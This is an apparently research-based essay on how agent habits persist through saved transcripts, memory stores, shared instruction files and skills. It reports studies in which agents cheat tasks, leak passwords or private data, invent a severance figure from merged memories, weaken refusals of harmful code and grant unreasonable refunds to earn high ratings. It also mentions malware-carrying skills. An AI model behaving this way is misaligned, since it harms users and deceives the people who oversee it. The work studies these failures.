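Neither study had real users choose transcripts. The drift results apply to ordinary use only if users sometimes keep a drifted run, perhaps because they liked its results or didn't notice the drift, and if the next session loads the transcript itself rather than a short summary. Both conditions are plausible for someone who resumes the same long session every morning. Users who start a new session for each job don't inherit drift this way.

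### Stored runs that later tasks retrieve

Resuming a session carries over one earlier run, while a store of past runs can carry over hundreds, including new runs that imitated older ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that used such a store, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short driving manoeuvres, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the software found one to four similar stored tasks and put them into the context as examples, along with the agent's earlier outputs for them.

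The researchers report that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This alone is weak evidence of imitation, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A further experiment with the driving agent provides stronger evidence. When the researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's earlier outputs with correct ones, performance improved immediately. The agent must therefore have been using the content of the stored outputs, including their errors.

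They also compared four policies for what to store. All four started with the same 100 or 180 examples, and each agent then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
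| Runs that passed a rough check | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that passed a strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing only strictly selected runs beat storing every run by 26 points for hospital records, 18 for driving and 3 for network attacks. The choice of runs affects later ones because the software shows the agent the selected runs again. With regeneration, careful selection does nothing for later runs.

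Errors could build up in the same way. A flawed run entered the store, a later run copied the flaw, and the copy entered the store too. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. When the driving agent stored every run, or every run that passed the rough check, it fell further and further behind the version with corrected examples. With the strict check, it gradually caught up and was ahead after roughly 2,000 tasks.

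Xiong and colleagues describe the strict check as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known correct answer. Users rarely have an answer key, so the strict figures show what a nearly perfect judge could achieve. The rough check may be more realistic. For hospital records, it accepted any run the agent considered complete, much like a user who saves whatever the agent reports as finished, and the results were still far better than storing nothing. For driving, another language model judged the runs, and the results were worse than storing nothing. Whether users' choices improve a store of runs therefore depends on how well users can recognise a good run, which probably varies a lot between tasks.

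*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) shows that agents can improve by reusing their own past runs when a reliable judge selects them. The agents stored only runs that the test environment had marked as successful. Their success rate rose from 73 to 89 per cent on household tasks in a text game, from 55 to 64 per cent on a puzzle about combining elements, and from 75 to 79 per cent on database queries. With a single attempt at each task, they did about as well as the original agent would with two or three attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best.

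Success was still an imperfect guide to which runs to copy, because some stored runs had succeeded despite bad decisions and led later runs to fail. When the researchers kept only the run for each task that had helped most as an example, success on the puzzle rose to 72 per cent. Five stores built by the same procedure also performed differently, because an early run could steer many later ones towards its own approach, and those runs then joined the store. Two users with the same agent and the same standards could therefore end up with different routines because, by chance, different runs succeeded first.

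### When the transcript drops out

Opening a fresh session ends a transcript's direct influence. In a long session, the influence fades as the software removes or condenses older material. The web-search agents in Choi and colleagues' study collected so many documents that the software had to replace earlier content with a summary. Before the summary, the receiving model showed many of the other model's habits. Afterwards, most of those habits moved back towards the receiving model's own. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related result: a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely while they remain in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns weakened this effect and let the model work accurately for longer. This was safe because the task didn't depend on anything older, which is rarely true of a real project.

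A stored run affects later runs only if the software retrieves it. Xiong and colleagues regularly deleted hospital-record runs that no recent task had retrieved. Under strict selection, the store shrank from 1,012 runs to 302 while accuracy stayed at 39 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the stored runs had contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Sarukkai and colleagues found that the software retrieved each new example less often as the store grew, so each addition had less effect.

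Deleting a transcript doesn't undo its effects. The files that the run changed stay in the project, as the cheats did in Wu and colleagues' takeover tasks. Later runs that imitated it may also be in the store under their own names, where they can keep serving as examples. That would be reproduction, and error propagation suggests it happens. Deleting the first flawed run while keeping its imitators would test this directly.

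## Custom instructions and shared configuration files

Most agent programs let users save written instructions once and load them into every new run. Unlike a saved transcript, which includes everything the agent visibly did, these instructions carry over only what the user noticed and put into words. Chat services usually call them custom instructions. Programming agents read them from files in the project folder, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md, a format that many agents share.

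A user who likes that an agent tested its changes before reporting might write "Run the tests before you report." That instruction leaves out much of what the agent did. The agent may also have picked the relevant tests, read the errors closely and added a test for the bug it had just fixed. Later runs will do those things about as often as before, unless the instruction happens to encourage them. Leaving things out is sometimes useful, because copying code or reusing a transcript also copies flaws the user didn't notice, while writing a new sentence does not.

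Users are also more likely to write down corrections than behaviours that already suit them. Anthropic advises adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude repeats a mistake, when a code review catches something it should have known, when the user retypes a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. The first three involve corrections. When Claude already does what the user wants, there is nothing to correct, so the behaviour may go unrecorded and disappear when the provider changes the model.

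Many saved instructions don't describe a behaviour clearly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of instruction files in public software projects. About 69 per cent were explicit, and 59 per cent also described a concrete action. At most 44 per cent asked for something that an observer could check in the finished files. "Run the tests", for example, can't be checked this way because running tests leaves no trace in the code.

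Yet rules like this are common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular projects, found that the most common specific subject in agent instructions was checking work before declaring it done. Just under half of the projects with agent instructions had such a rule. The median set of instructions was 818 words long.

### How the text reaches the model

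When Claude Code starts, it joins the organisation's instruction file, the user's personal file and the project's file, in that order. Later files don't override earlier ones, and the model receives the combined text as a user message after the system prompt. Because the text is only context, the model weighs it against the task and everything else it has received. Users who need something to happen every time can write a hook, a command that the program runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

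A rule in the project's main CLAUDE.md also persists more reliably within a run than one typed into the chat, because Claude Code rereads that file after it summarises a long conversation.

An instruction file can also fail to load without anyone noticing. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. If someone adds a CLAUDE.local.md for private preferences, the team's AGENTS.md stops loading in their own sessions but still loads for their colleagues.

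### How often agents follow the files

The cleanest way to measure compliance is to ask for something the agent would never do otherwise. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The study covered 1,650 sessions, and without the instruction the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the instruction at the top of a 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7 per cent of functions. The instruction had this effect without any selection among runs.

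In McMillan's test of one simple rule, the layout of the instruction file made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60 per cent with a 25-line file and 64 per cent with a 500-line file, and adding a second file that forbade the comments the rule required had no measurable effect. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because it says longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's result doesn't support that for the rule he tested, but he tracked only that rule, and agents may have followed others in the long files less often.

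Compliance depended much more on the task, ranging from 45 per cent when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84 per cent when it built a button. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, and its odds dropped by an average of 5.6 per cent with each additional function. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and it varied between tasks, so it needs replication.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) put a similar rule into the instruction files of 86 Python tasks and changed only its wording. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every new or changed function had the comment.

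| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify a function…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify a function without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The same sentence can produce a strong habit in one agent and almost none in another. Adding a reason strengthened the habit in gpt-oss-120b but weakened it in Sonnet 5. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in a different program, so the low scores could come from the models, the program or the combination. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence of each type, so some differences may be due to the wording. Still, a user who switches agents could lose a habit without changing the file.

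Both experiments used an artificial rule. Voria and colleagues studied instructions that developers really write, generating small programs to check whether agents' contributions to real projects followed them. They could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the contributions it applied to, but they always followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 per cent. The median instruction applied to only three contributions, which makes these extremes likely. But even among instructions that applied to at least five, agents followed 86 per cent either always or never.

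These figures are rough. When the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, 29 per cent didn't test the instruction correctly, often because they accepted only the exact example given in the file. This makes agents look less compliant than they are. Other programs passed contributions that had nothing to check, which makes agents look more compliant. The study also had no comparison runs without the instruction files. Some agents would have followed some of the rules anyway, for instance because the existing code already did, so the 59.8 per cent figure doesn't measure inheritance.

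When an agent follows a given rule either nearly always or nearly never, a user can find out which by checking a few runs. It is much harder to tell whether following the rule improves the work.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and files generated by a language model lowered it by about 2 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by about 20 per cent or more and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent, because agents ran more tests and explored more of the project.

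The agents followed the files' instructions, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the files named it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that gap exists because the projects that name a tool are the ones that need it, but agents also used project-specific tools more when the researchers added the files to the same tasks. The files passed on routines but did not clearly make success more likely. Users may still want those routines, since the tests measured only whether the code worked, and many rules concern conventions that such tests don't cover.

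### Files that mostly grow

An instruction file is one of the few records that users amend over many rounds, so their choices can accumulate in it. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded history, and the median file ended with 39.

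Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in mass rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. The files then grew again, by 4.8 per cent per saved change, compared with 2.8 per cent before the first rewrite.

Outside these rewrites, the longer an instruction had been in the file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there, and deleting it then seems riskier than keeping it. Only 0.9 per cent of instructions came with a recorded reason.

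A short calculation shows why this leads to endless growth. Suppose the chance that someone deletes an instruction of age a, counted in saved changes, is at most e^(−ba), where b is the rate of forgetting. These chances add up to a finite total over all ages, so some share P of instructions is never deleted. A file that gains A instructions per change will therefore grow by about A × P per change in the long run. Chakrabarti's fitted estimate of P is 74.5 per cent, excluding mass rewrites.

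Old rules may instead have survived because they were the best of those written at the time. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and several others, and they fitted the data worse. An experiment provides more direct support. Agents maintained a list of instructions for 51 rounds, with feedback on what had failed. Without comments, the lists ended up 211 per cent larger than the reference list, compared with 1.4 per cent when each instruction had a comment explaining it. The results met the same share of requirements in both cases. Claude Code users can already add similar explanations to CLAUDE.md as HTML comments, which the program removes before the model receives the file.

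Not every file grows like this. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research showing that most .cursorrules files, used by the code editor Cursor, never changed after they were created. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that changes to AGENTS.md mostly fine-tuned existing instructions. Files that do grow mainly gain separate rules, unlike Dawkins's biomorphs, where each round of selection pushed one figure further in a chosen direction.

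### Copying from person to person

When configuration files are shared, one person's decision about one run can affect thousands of later runs by people who never saw that decision. If a developer adds a line to a CLAUDE.md in the project's shared repository, every colleague's agent loads it after their next update. Claude Code also lets an organisation install one instruction file on all its machines, and individual developers can't exclude that file through the usual setting.

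Rules also spread when developers copy them between projects. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined Cursor rule files in public projects and found that, excluding complete copies, an average of 16.3 per cent of the lines in a project's rule files exactly duplicated lines elsewhere. One example was "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication". Some of the duplicated lines came from public template collections and others from similar projects.

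People also share skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when the skill's description seems to fit the task. The main public registry, skills.sh, ranks skills by installations. *@skills* (2026) counted 56,804 skill folders in the projects it indexed in July 2026.

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 public skills with one another. Exact duplicates made up 14.6 per cent, and 66.8 per cent closely matched at least one other skill. In 95.3 per cent of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. A close match doesn't prove copying, because two people can write similar instructions independently. Some accounts also republish other people's skills in bulk, but 56.1 per cent of skills still had a close match when the ten largest accounts were excluded.

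Among matching skills with the same name, 97 per cent of pairs differed somewhere. Public skills therefore vary, some spread more widely than others, and copies resemble each other, which roughly meets the three conditions in Lewontin's summary of natural selection. But the best version doesn't reliably replace the others. For 67 per cent of the skills in these families, a more complete version existed elsewhere, as measured by length, code blocks and coverage of the instructions.

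A near-copy may also lack the trait that matters. Zhu, Guo and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed password-stealing malware. Most skills that closely matched these had the same harmless instructions but not the malware. A user who copies a whole file can pass on content they never noticed, though editing the copy can remove it.

A persona text describes a character for the model to adopt, including how it should speak, what it should care about and sometimes its name. Users can manually save the text, paste it into a new chat or post it for others. It works with any provider's model, although each model may perform the character differently. Some services also package such texts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, includes OpenAI's GPT Store, where users can get customised versions of ChatGPT that other people have made.

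A shared rule becomes a trait of many agents only if they act on it, and the results from Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that compliance will vary widely. People also tend to choose what to copy by its name, popularity or apparent good sense, often before seeing how it changes a single run. When they do, the text spreads without help from the disposition it describes. The disposition itself reproduces only if the resulting behaviour causes the next copy. This happens when a user shares a rule because good work followed, and it could also happen if a persona text led the model to encourage users to save and repost it. Since a model can help rewrite the text, improvements don't have to come from chance copying errors.

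### Keeping only the edits that pass a test

Users judge a new rule informally, if at all. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with an explicit test. The Salesforce system it describes edits an agent's harness, which is everything around the model, including its prompts, tools, skills and the control flow that determines what happens next. The model's weights never change, so any inherited difference must come from the harness.

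Each round starts from an earlier version of the harness, called the parent. The system looks at evidence such as failed runs, or the difference between successful and failed attempts at the same task, and proposes one small addition. It then runs the edited version, the child, several times on each task. For task t, Δₜ is the child's success rate minus the parent's. Two totals decide whether the child can stay in the running:

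gain = Σ Δₜ

loss = Σ max(−Δₜ, 0)

The net gain must be positive and the loss must not exceed a small tolerance. Suppose an edit raises success on one task from 0 to 60 per cent but lowers it on another from 100 to 80. The net gain is 0.4, but the loss is 0.2, so the edit fails if the tolerance is 0.1. A separate agent then reviews the evidence and either promotes or reverts the edit. Before a promoted child can become a parent, the system tests it again on tasks that its ancestors could solve. The system also archives rejected versions, since one of them may contain an addition that is useful combined with others.

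This is cumulative selection in Dawkins's sense. Zhang and colleagues call it natural selection because nobody picks the winners by hand, but it is arguably closer to selective breeding, since people chose the tasks and the standard of success.

With GPT-5.5 as the fixed model, the harness raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 75.5 to 83.2 per cent. Selection and scoring used the same tasks, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the improvement carries over to other work. The browser test is more convincing because it used separate tasks for scoring. The system selected edits using 300 invented tasks, keeping 26 edits and reverting 36, and the researchers then scored the final harness on 1,260 different tasks. Success rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent, counting any run that broke the rules as a failure. The number of rule-breaking runs fell from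 293 to 17, although safeguards in the software may have contributed. Selecting for high scores therefore doesn't always favour cheating, although it seemed to in the flight-delay experiment of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka.

In a third test, most of the improvement on the training tasks was specific to those tasks or due to luck. The score on the training tasks, which were used for selection, rose from about 50 to 100 per cent. On 41 new tasks of the same kind, the agent solved 28 instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The version with the best training score was also not the best on the new tasks.

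A user who tries out a new rule has far weaker protection against the same error. If an agent already succeeds in 60 per cent of runs, a useless rule has a 60 per cent chance of appearing to work the first time, and about a 22 per cent chance of appearing to work three times in a row. Few users run the old and new versions side by side, or check whether a rule has made some other task worse. Chakrabarti's results suggest that a rule will probably stay in the file once it has been added.

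Even so, the two kinds of selection produced similar rules. All seven skills that DarwinX added for Terminal-Bench were about checking the work, for example against the task's requirements before finishing. Checking is also the most common specific subject in the instructions people write for their agents. The researchers added the skills as a group and can't say how much each contributed, but asking for more checking seems to help.

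An explicit test is useful only if it measures the right outcome. Zhang and colleagues decided against evolving the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because the signal available during selection recorded whether the agent had finished, not whether it had fixed the bug. A user who keeps a rule because the agent then reported success is relying on much the same signal.

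## Memory that the agent writes for itself

Besides loading instruction files, many agents now write notes as they work and read them in later sessions. A correction or an approving remark can therefore change later runs even if the user never decided to save anything. These notes contain the model's interpretation of what happened, which may be shorter and clearer than a full record of the run but may also be wrong.

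### From a remark to a note

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes auto memory, a Claude Code feature that is on by default. During a session, the model writes a note when it judges that something would be useful in a future conversation. A note can cover the user's role and preferences, the state of the project, where to find outside information, or feedback. Feedback includes both corrections and approaches the user has confirmed.

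People mostly write corrections in instruction files, so notes on approaches the user has confirmed add what those files usually lack. If an agent tests its changes before reporting and the user replies, "Good, keep doing that," the agent can save a feedback note about a habit that already suited the user. If a user silently keeps the better of two sessions, the agent has no comment to record.

Claude Code stores the notes on the user's machine, in a separate folder for each code repository. Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists the notes, one per line. A new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens a note only when it needs it. A later run may therefore start with a one-line description of a habit and never load the full note.

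The limit on the index also forces some forgetting. When the index gets close to the limit, Claude Code reminds the model to merge entries or drop stale ones. If the index still exceeds the limit, new sessions don't load the excess. CLAUDE.md files are under no comparable pressure to stay short, which may be one reason they tend to keep growing.

Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or the model removes them. A note can therefore outlast every record of the conversation that prompted it. The user can still read, edit or delete the note, but may be unable to check whether it fairly reflects what they said.

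Auto memory skips anything that the user's CLAUDE.md files already cover, so the agent is less likely to copy a rule from those files into its notes. If the user deletes a line telling the agent to test its work, for example, that should usually end the line's influence. The notes also stay on one machine, so colleagues don't inherit them as they would a line in a shared file.

ChatGPT's memory is harder to trace. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from information that ChatGPT derives from past chats. Saved memories are separate items that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Information from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember, and a newer version of the feature continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, so the same memory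 may affect one answer and not the next. Users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and some of the sources behind a response, but either may be incomplete.

The same information can also exist in several places. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. If someone turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the old chats that remain. A remembered preference can come back this way even if no later run acted on it.

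### Storing the picks

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested what happens when an agent's memory consists of selected answers. The set-up resembles a user asking for several drafts and keeping one. A model wrote four answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, and an automatic evaluator chose one answer per question. The evaluator had a built-in bias towards either longer answers or answers that appealed to authority with phrases such as "studies show". Liu stored the chosen answers, and a later agent retrieved some of them while answering new questions. For comparison, the later agent also used a memory of answers chosen by an unbiased evaluator.

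Liu compared the new answers from the two memories using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one set of scores into the other. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest model tested, the length bias produced a distance of 13.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9.05 to 21.10. So a preference applied only in choosing which answers to store in memory also changed later answers.

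The distance also grew with the share of biased picks in the memory, from 1.2 at 20 per cent to 6.1 at 60 per cent and 9.7 at 100 per cent. The 9.7 should be comparable to the 13.18, and another part of the study gives 6.82 for what appears to be the same comparison, so only the rough size of the effect is informative. The unit is also unclear, because Liu defines the distance on evaluator scores, which would hardly differ by 13. It may be in words. In that case, the later answers shifted by more than the 8-word difference between the biased picks, which averaged 298 words, and the unbiased ones, which averaged 290. The distance also has no sign, so it can't show by itself that the later answers were longer.

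The authority bias didn't carry over. In 15 controlled runs, three in each of five configurations, the distance was 0.00. Liu also reports an authority effect of 11.45, rising to 16.80 after summarising, but those figures come from one earlier run that the controlled runs didn't replicate, so they shouldn't count as evidence of inheritance.

Two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed a distance of 0.00 for the length bias. Liu suggests that newer models may give the current task more weight than retrieved examples. The exact zeros could also come from the temperature of zero that Liu reports using, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the four candidates were almost identical, both evaluators would have picked the same text, and the two memories would have matched. The selection differential, S, would then be zero, and the experiment couldn't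 have measured heritability. But the older model's picks differed in length, so its candidates must have varied somewhat, and the setting may not have applied everywhere.

The comparison of models used only 12 questions to fill the memory and six to test the later agent, with three random seeds for the DeepSeek models and one for Claude. The experiment therefore shows that picking can pass on a style through memory in one older model. It doesn't establish how often this happens, or that newer models are immune.

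### What summarising removes and adds

Memory software often merges or summarises what it has stored, a step known as consolidation. When Liu had a model summarise the stored answers, the distance for the length bias fell from 13.18 to 2.03, probably because summarising a long answer shortens it, so the later agent no longer sees a long example to imitate.

Summarising had the opposite effect on appeals to authority. They rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, probably because phrases like "studies show" accompany the main claims, which a summary keeps. Summarising can therefore make one habit less frequent in the stored text and another more frequent. The controlled runs suggest that the increase in these phrases didn't change later behaviour.

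A summary can preserve a description of a habit better than an example of it. Even a short summary can include the sentence "This user prefers long answers." Notes like those in Claude Code may therefore pass on a preference that a compressed set of examples would lose.

Consolidation can also add information that was not in the original material. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that handled two emails about severance pay. One set an employee's pay at £15,000, and the other set a second employee's at £25,000. The memory software combined them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. This change belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation.

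### Withdrawing the original instruction

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether a habit saved in an agent's memory can outlast the instruction that started it. The agent's self-description, a text loaded at the start of each run, told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Under this version, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted speed and confidence, and it chose what to save in its memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memory unchanged.

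The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, gave advice on five uncertain situations, including an urgent security patch and a contract with a vague clause. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Favours immediate action | Thoroughness | Attention to uncertainty | Strength of the edited style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
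| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edited style had risen by 5.0 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description, it was still 3.4 points above its starting level:

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So 68 per cent of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 65 per cent for favouring immediate action and 94 per cent each for thoroughness and attention to uncertainty. The agent's match with its current self-description dropped to 3.6. Someone who read only the restored description would have expected a much more cautious agent.

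The exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, because the experiment used five tasks, one small model, one reported run and a model as the only judge. The edited style had also reached the top of the scale before the agent had any memory, so the scores couldn't show whether memory strengthened it further.

Tallam also didn't test whether an agent that kept the original, cautious description would have saved the same preferences. It might have, because the user directly asked for decisive answers in the five messages and complained in one that the team hated long analysis. The remaining 68 per cent could therefore come from the user's remarks rather than the withdrawn description. If so, the result is at least as relevant to user selection, because a few preferences expressed in conversation would have been enough to make later advice less cautious, despite a cautious self-description.

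### Old errors in new notes

Later runs can read a mistaken note and act on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct effect, which they call error reproduction. When a run follows a mistaken note, its transcript contains the mistake. The agent later draws lessons from that transcript and writes a new note with the same error. Deleting the first note then doesn't remove the error, because the new note and the transcript remain.

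They break one round of this process into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the material for a new note includes a run that had read a faulty note. The second, α, is the chance that the new note is then faulty too. The third, η, is the chance that the software stores it. The chance that all three happen is

q × α × η

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new note in ten would be a stored faulty note with a faulty predecessor. Software can lower any of the three values, for example by rejecting doubtful notes before storing them. Errors would multiply only if each faulty note led, on average, to more than one new faulty note before it disappeared, and the product of the three values doesn't measure that. A new note may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to its predecessor.

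Wang and colleagues tested several memory designs on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Three models each completed ten rounds of practice and memory updates, and the researchers measured success on separate tasks. In the best-performing design, the agent kept records of past runs, wrote guidance from them when a new task required it, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

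| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Past runs, with any guidance discarded after use | 59.9 |
| Past runs only | 53.5 |
| Notes drawn from past runs | 49.0 |
| Past runs and notes | 49.3 |

A basic agent without memory averaged about 41 per cent, so stored notes helped on average, but less than going back to the original runs. The best design also learned which kind of guidance to write for each type of task, which may explain part of its lead.

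A narrower comparison isolates the effect of keeping the guidance by having the agent write it for the current task and then either discard it or store it for later. In four combinations of model and task, success was 3 to 28 percentage points higher when the agent discarded the guidance than when it stored it. This is good evidence that stored notes can make later work worse, but the difference could come from direct reuse, reproduction or both.

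In another test, wrong notes had only a small direct effect. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23 per cent of the time without notes, 40 per cent with useful notes and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. The drop from incorrect notes amounts to about one task. The gain from useful notes was much larger, which helps explain why developers build these memories despite the risk.

The evidence for reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored note if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. For each newer note, they traced which older notes had been in context during the runs that produced it. In most of six settings, notes with a flagged predecessor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. An agent retrieves notes about difficult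 work when it faces more difficult work, so an old note and its successor may both appear harmful even if neither contains an error. The researchers call the result an association and don't claim that one note caused the other.

A stronger test would be to plant a recognisable error in one note, then delete that note after the agent has written others. Parallel runs that never had the note would show how often the same error arises independently.

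Checking notes before storing them helped in one case but not in another. When GPT-5.5 screened new notes for a shopping agent, the agent's success rate rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when the researchers added screened notes to the design that normally discarded its guidance, the success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Apparently, a note can look sound but still be a poor guide to the next task. The same problem affects a user who approves a note because it correctly describes what worked last time.

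### Comparing with an agent that has no memory

If mistakes and bad habits build up in memory, an agent should get worse over a long period of use, but a worsening record doesn't by itself show that memory is responsible. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an email assistant handle 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The total number of unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information, rose over the period. It also rose for an assistant without memory, because the volume of email was growing rapidly and its subjects were becoming more sensitive.

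Agents with memory had more violations than those without. To measure the difference, the researchers changed only what was in the memory. They built it from a growing number of past messages, froze it every 200 messages, and gave the agent the same 40 test requests each time. They counted a reply as a memory-induced violation if it was unsafe, the agent's reply to the same request without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

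In two simulated offices, the rate of such violations usually rose as the memory grew. It reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent in designs that search widely through old material, and mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent in one that favours recent messages. The upward trend largely persisted when the researchers shuffled the past messages, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but showed the same upward trend.

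They also tested agents that keep notes in plain files, as Claude Code does. The agent had saved a note about a routine, such as checking whether a service was running, that could expose passwords if repeated. The researchers left this note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. In all seven combinations of model and software, the agent exposed passwords more often as the memory grew. The researchers suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling passwords seem routine. A habit could therefore become stronger because the memory around it grew, without anyone selecting it.

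*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each agent that updated itself with a copy that didn't. The agents worked as personal assistants, with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The updating agents could revise their instructions, memory or tools after feedback, and users never edited those files themselves. On later tasks, the updating agents failed safety tests in 316 of 720 cases, while the copies failed in none.

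The zero is partly due to the researchers searching for task sequences in which the updating agent failed and its copy didn't. Across all the versions of the tasks that the search produced, the updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the copies failed 833 (24 per cent). An 8-point difference is substantial, but most of the failures would probably have happened without updates. The difference may also be smaller in ordinary use, since the search favoured tasks where updates did harm.

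Paired comparisons should count failures in both directions. In these results, only the updating agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Some of those differences are due to chance, and some updates may have made the agent safer, so counting only the 514 would have made the updates look more harmful than they were. The measure that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used also counts failures in only one direction, but it requires the unsafe content to match a retrieved memory, which should exclude many accidental differences.

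Agents that could change only their memory had safety failures in 89 of 240 selected tests. These failures often happened when an update removed the context in which information applied. For example, permission to combine personal records for a medical appointment might turn into a general habit of combining them. The updates also helped agents complete tasks. On the selected tests, the updating agents completed 47.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the copies.

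*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a programming agent. The agent worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context. Adding the strategies therefore weakened refusals, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was due to their content or to having more text about routine programming in the context. The password experiment suggests that extra text alone could matter. Adding notes of equal length on an unrelated subject would help to tell the two explanations apart.

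### When the user's approval becomes a rule

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to user selection. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored its actions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

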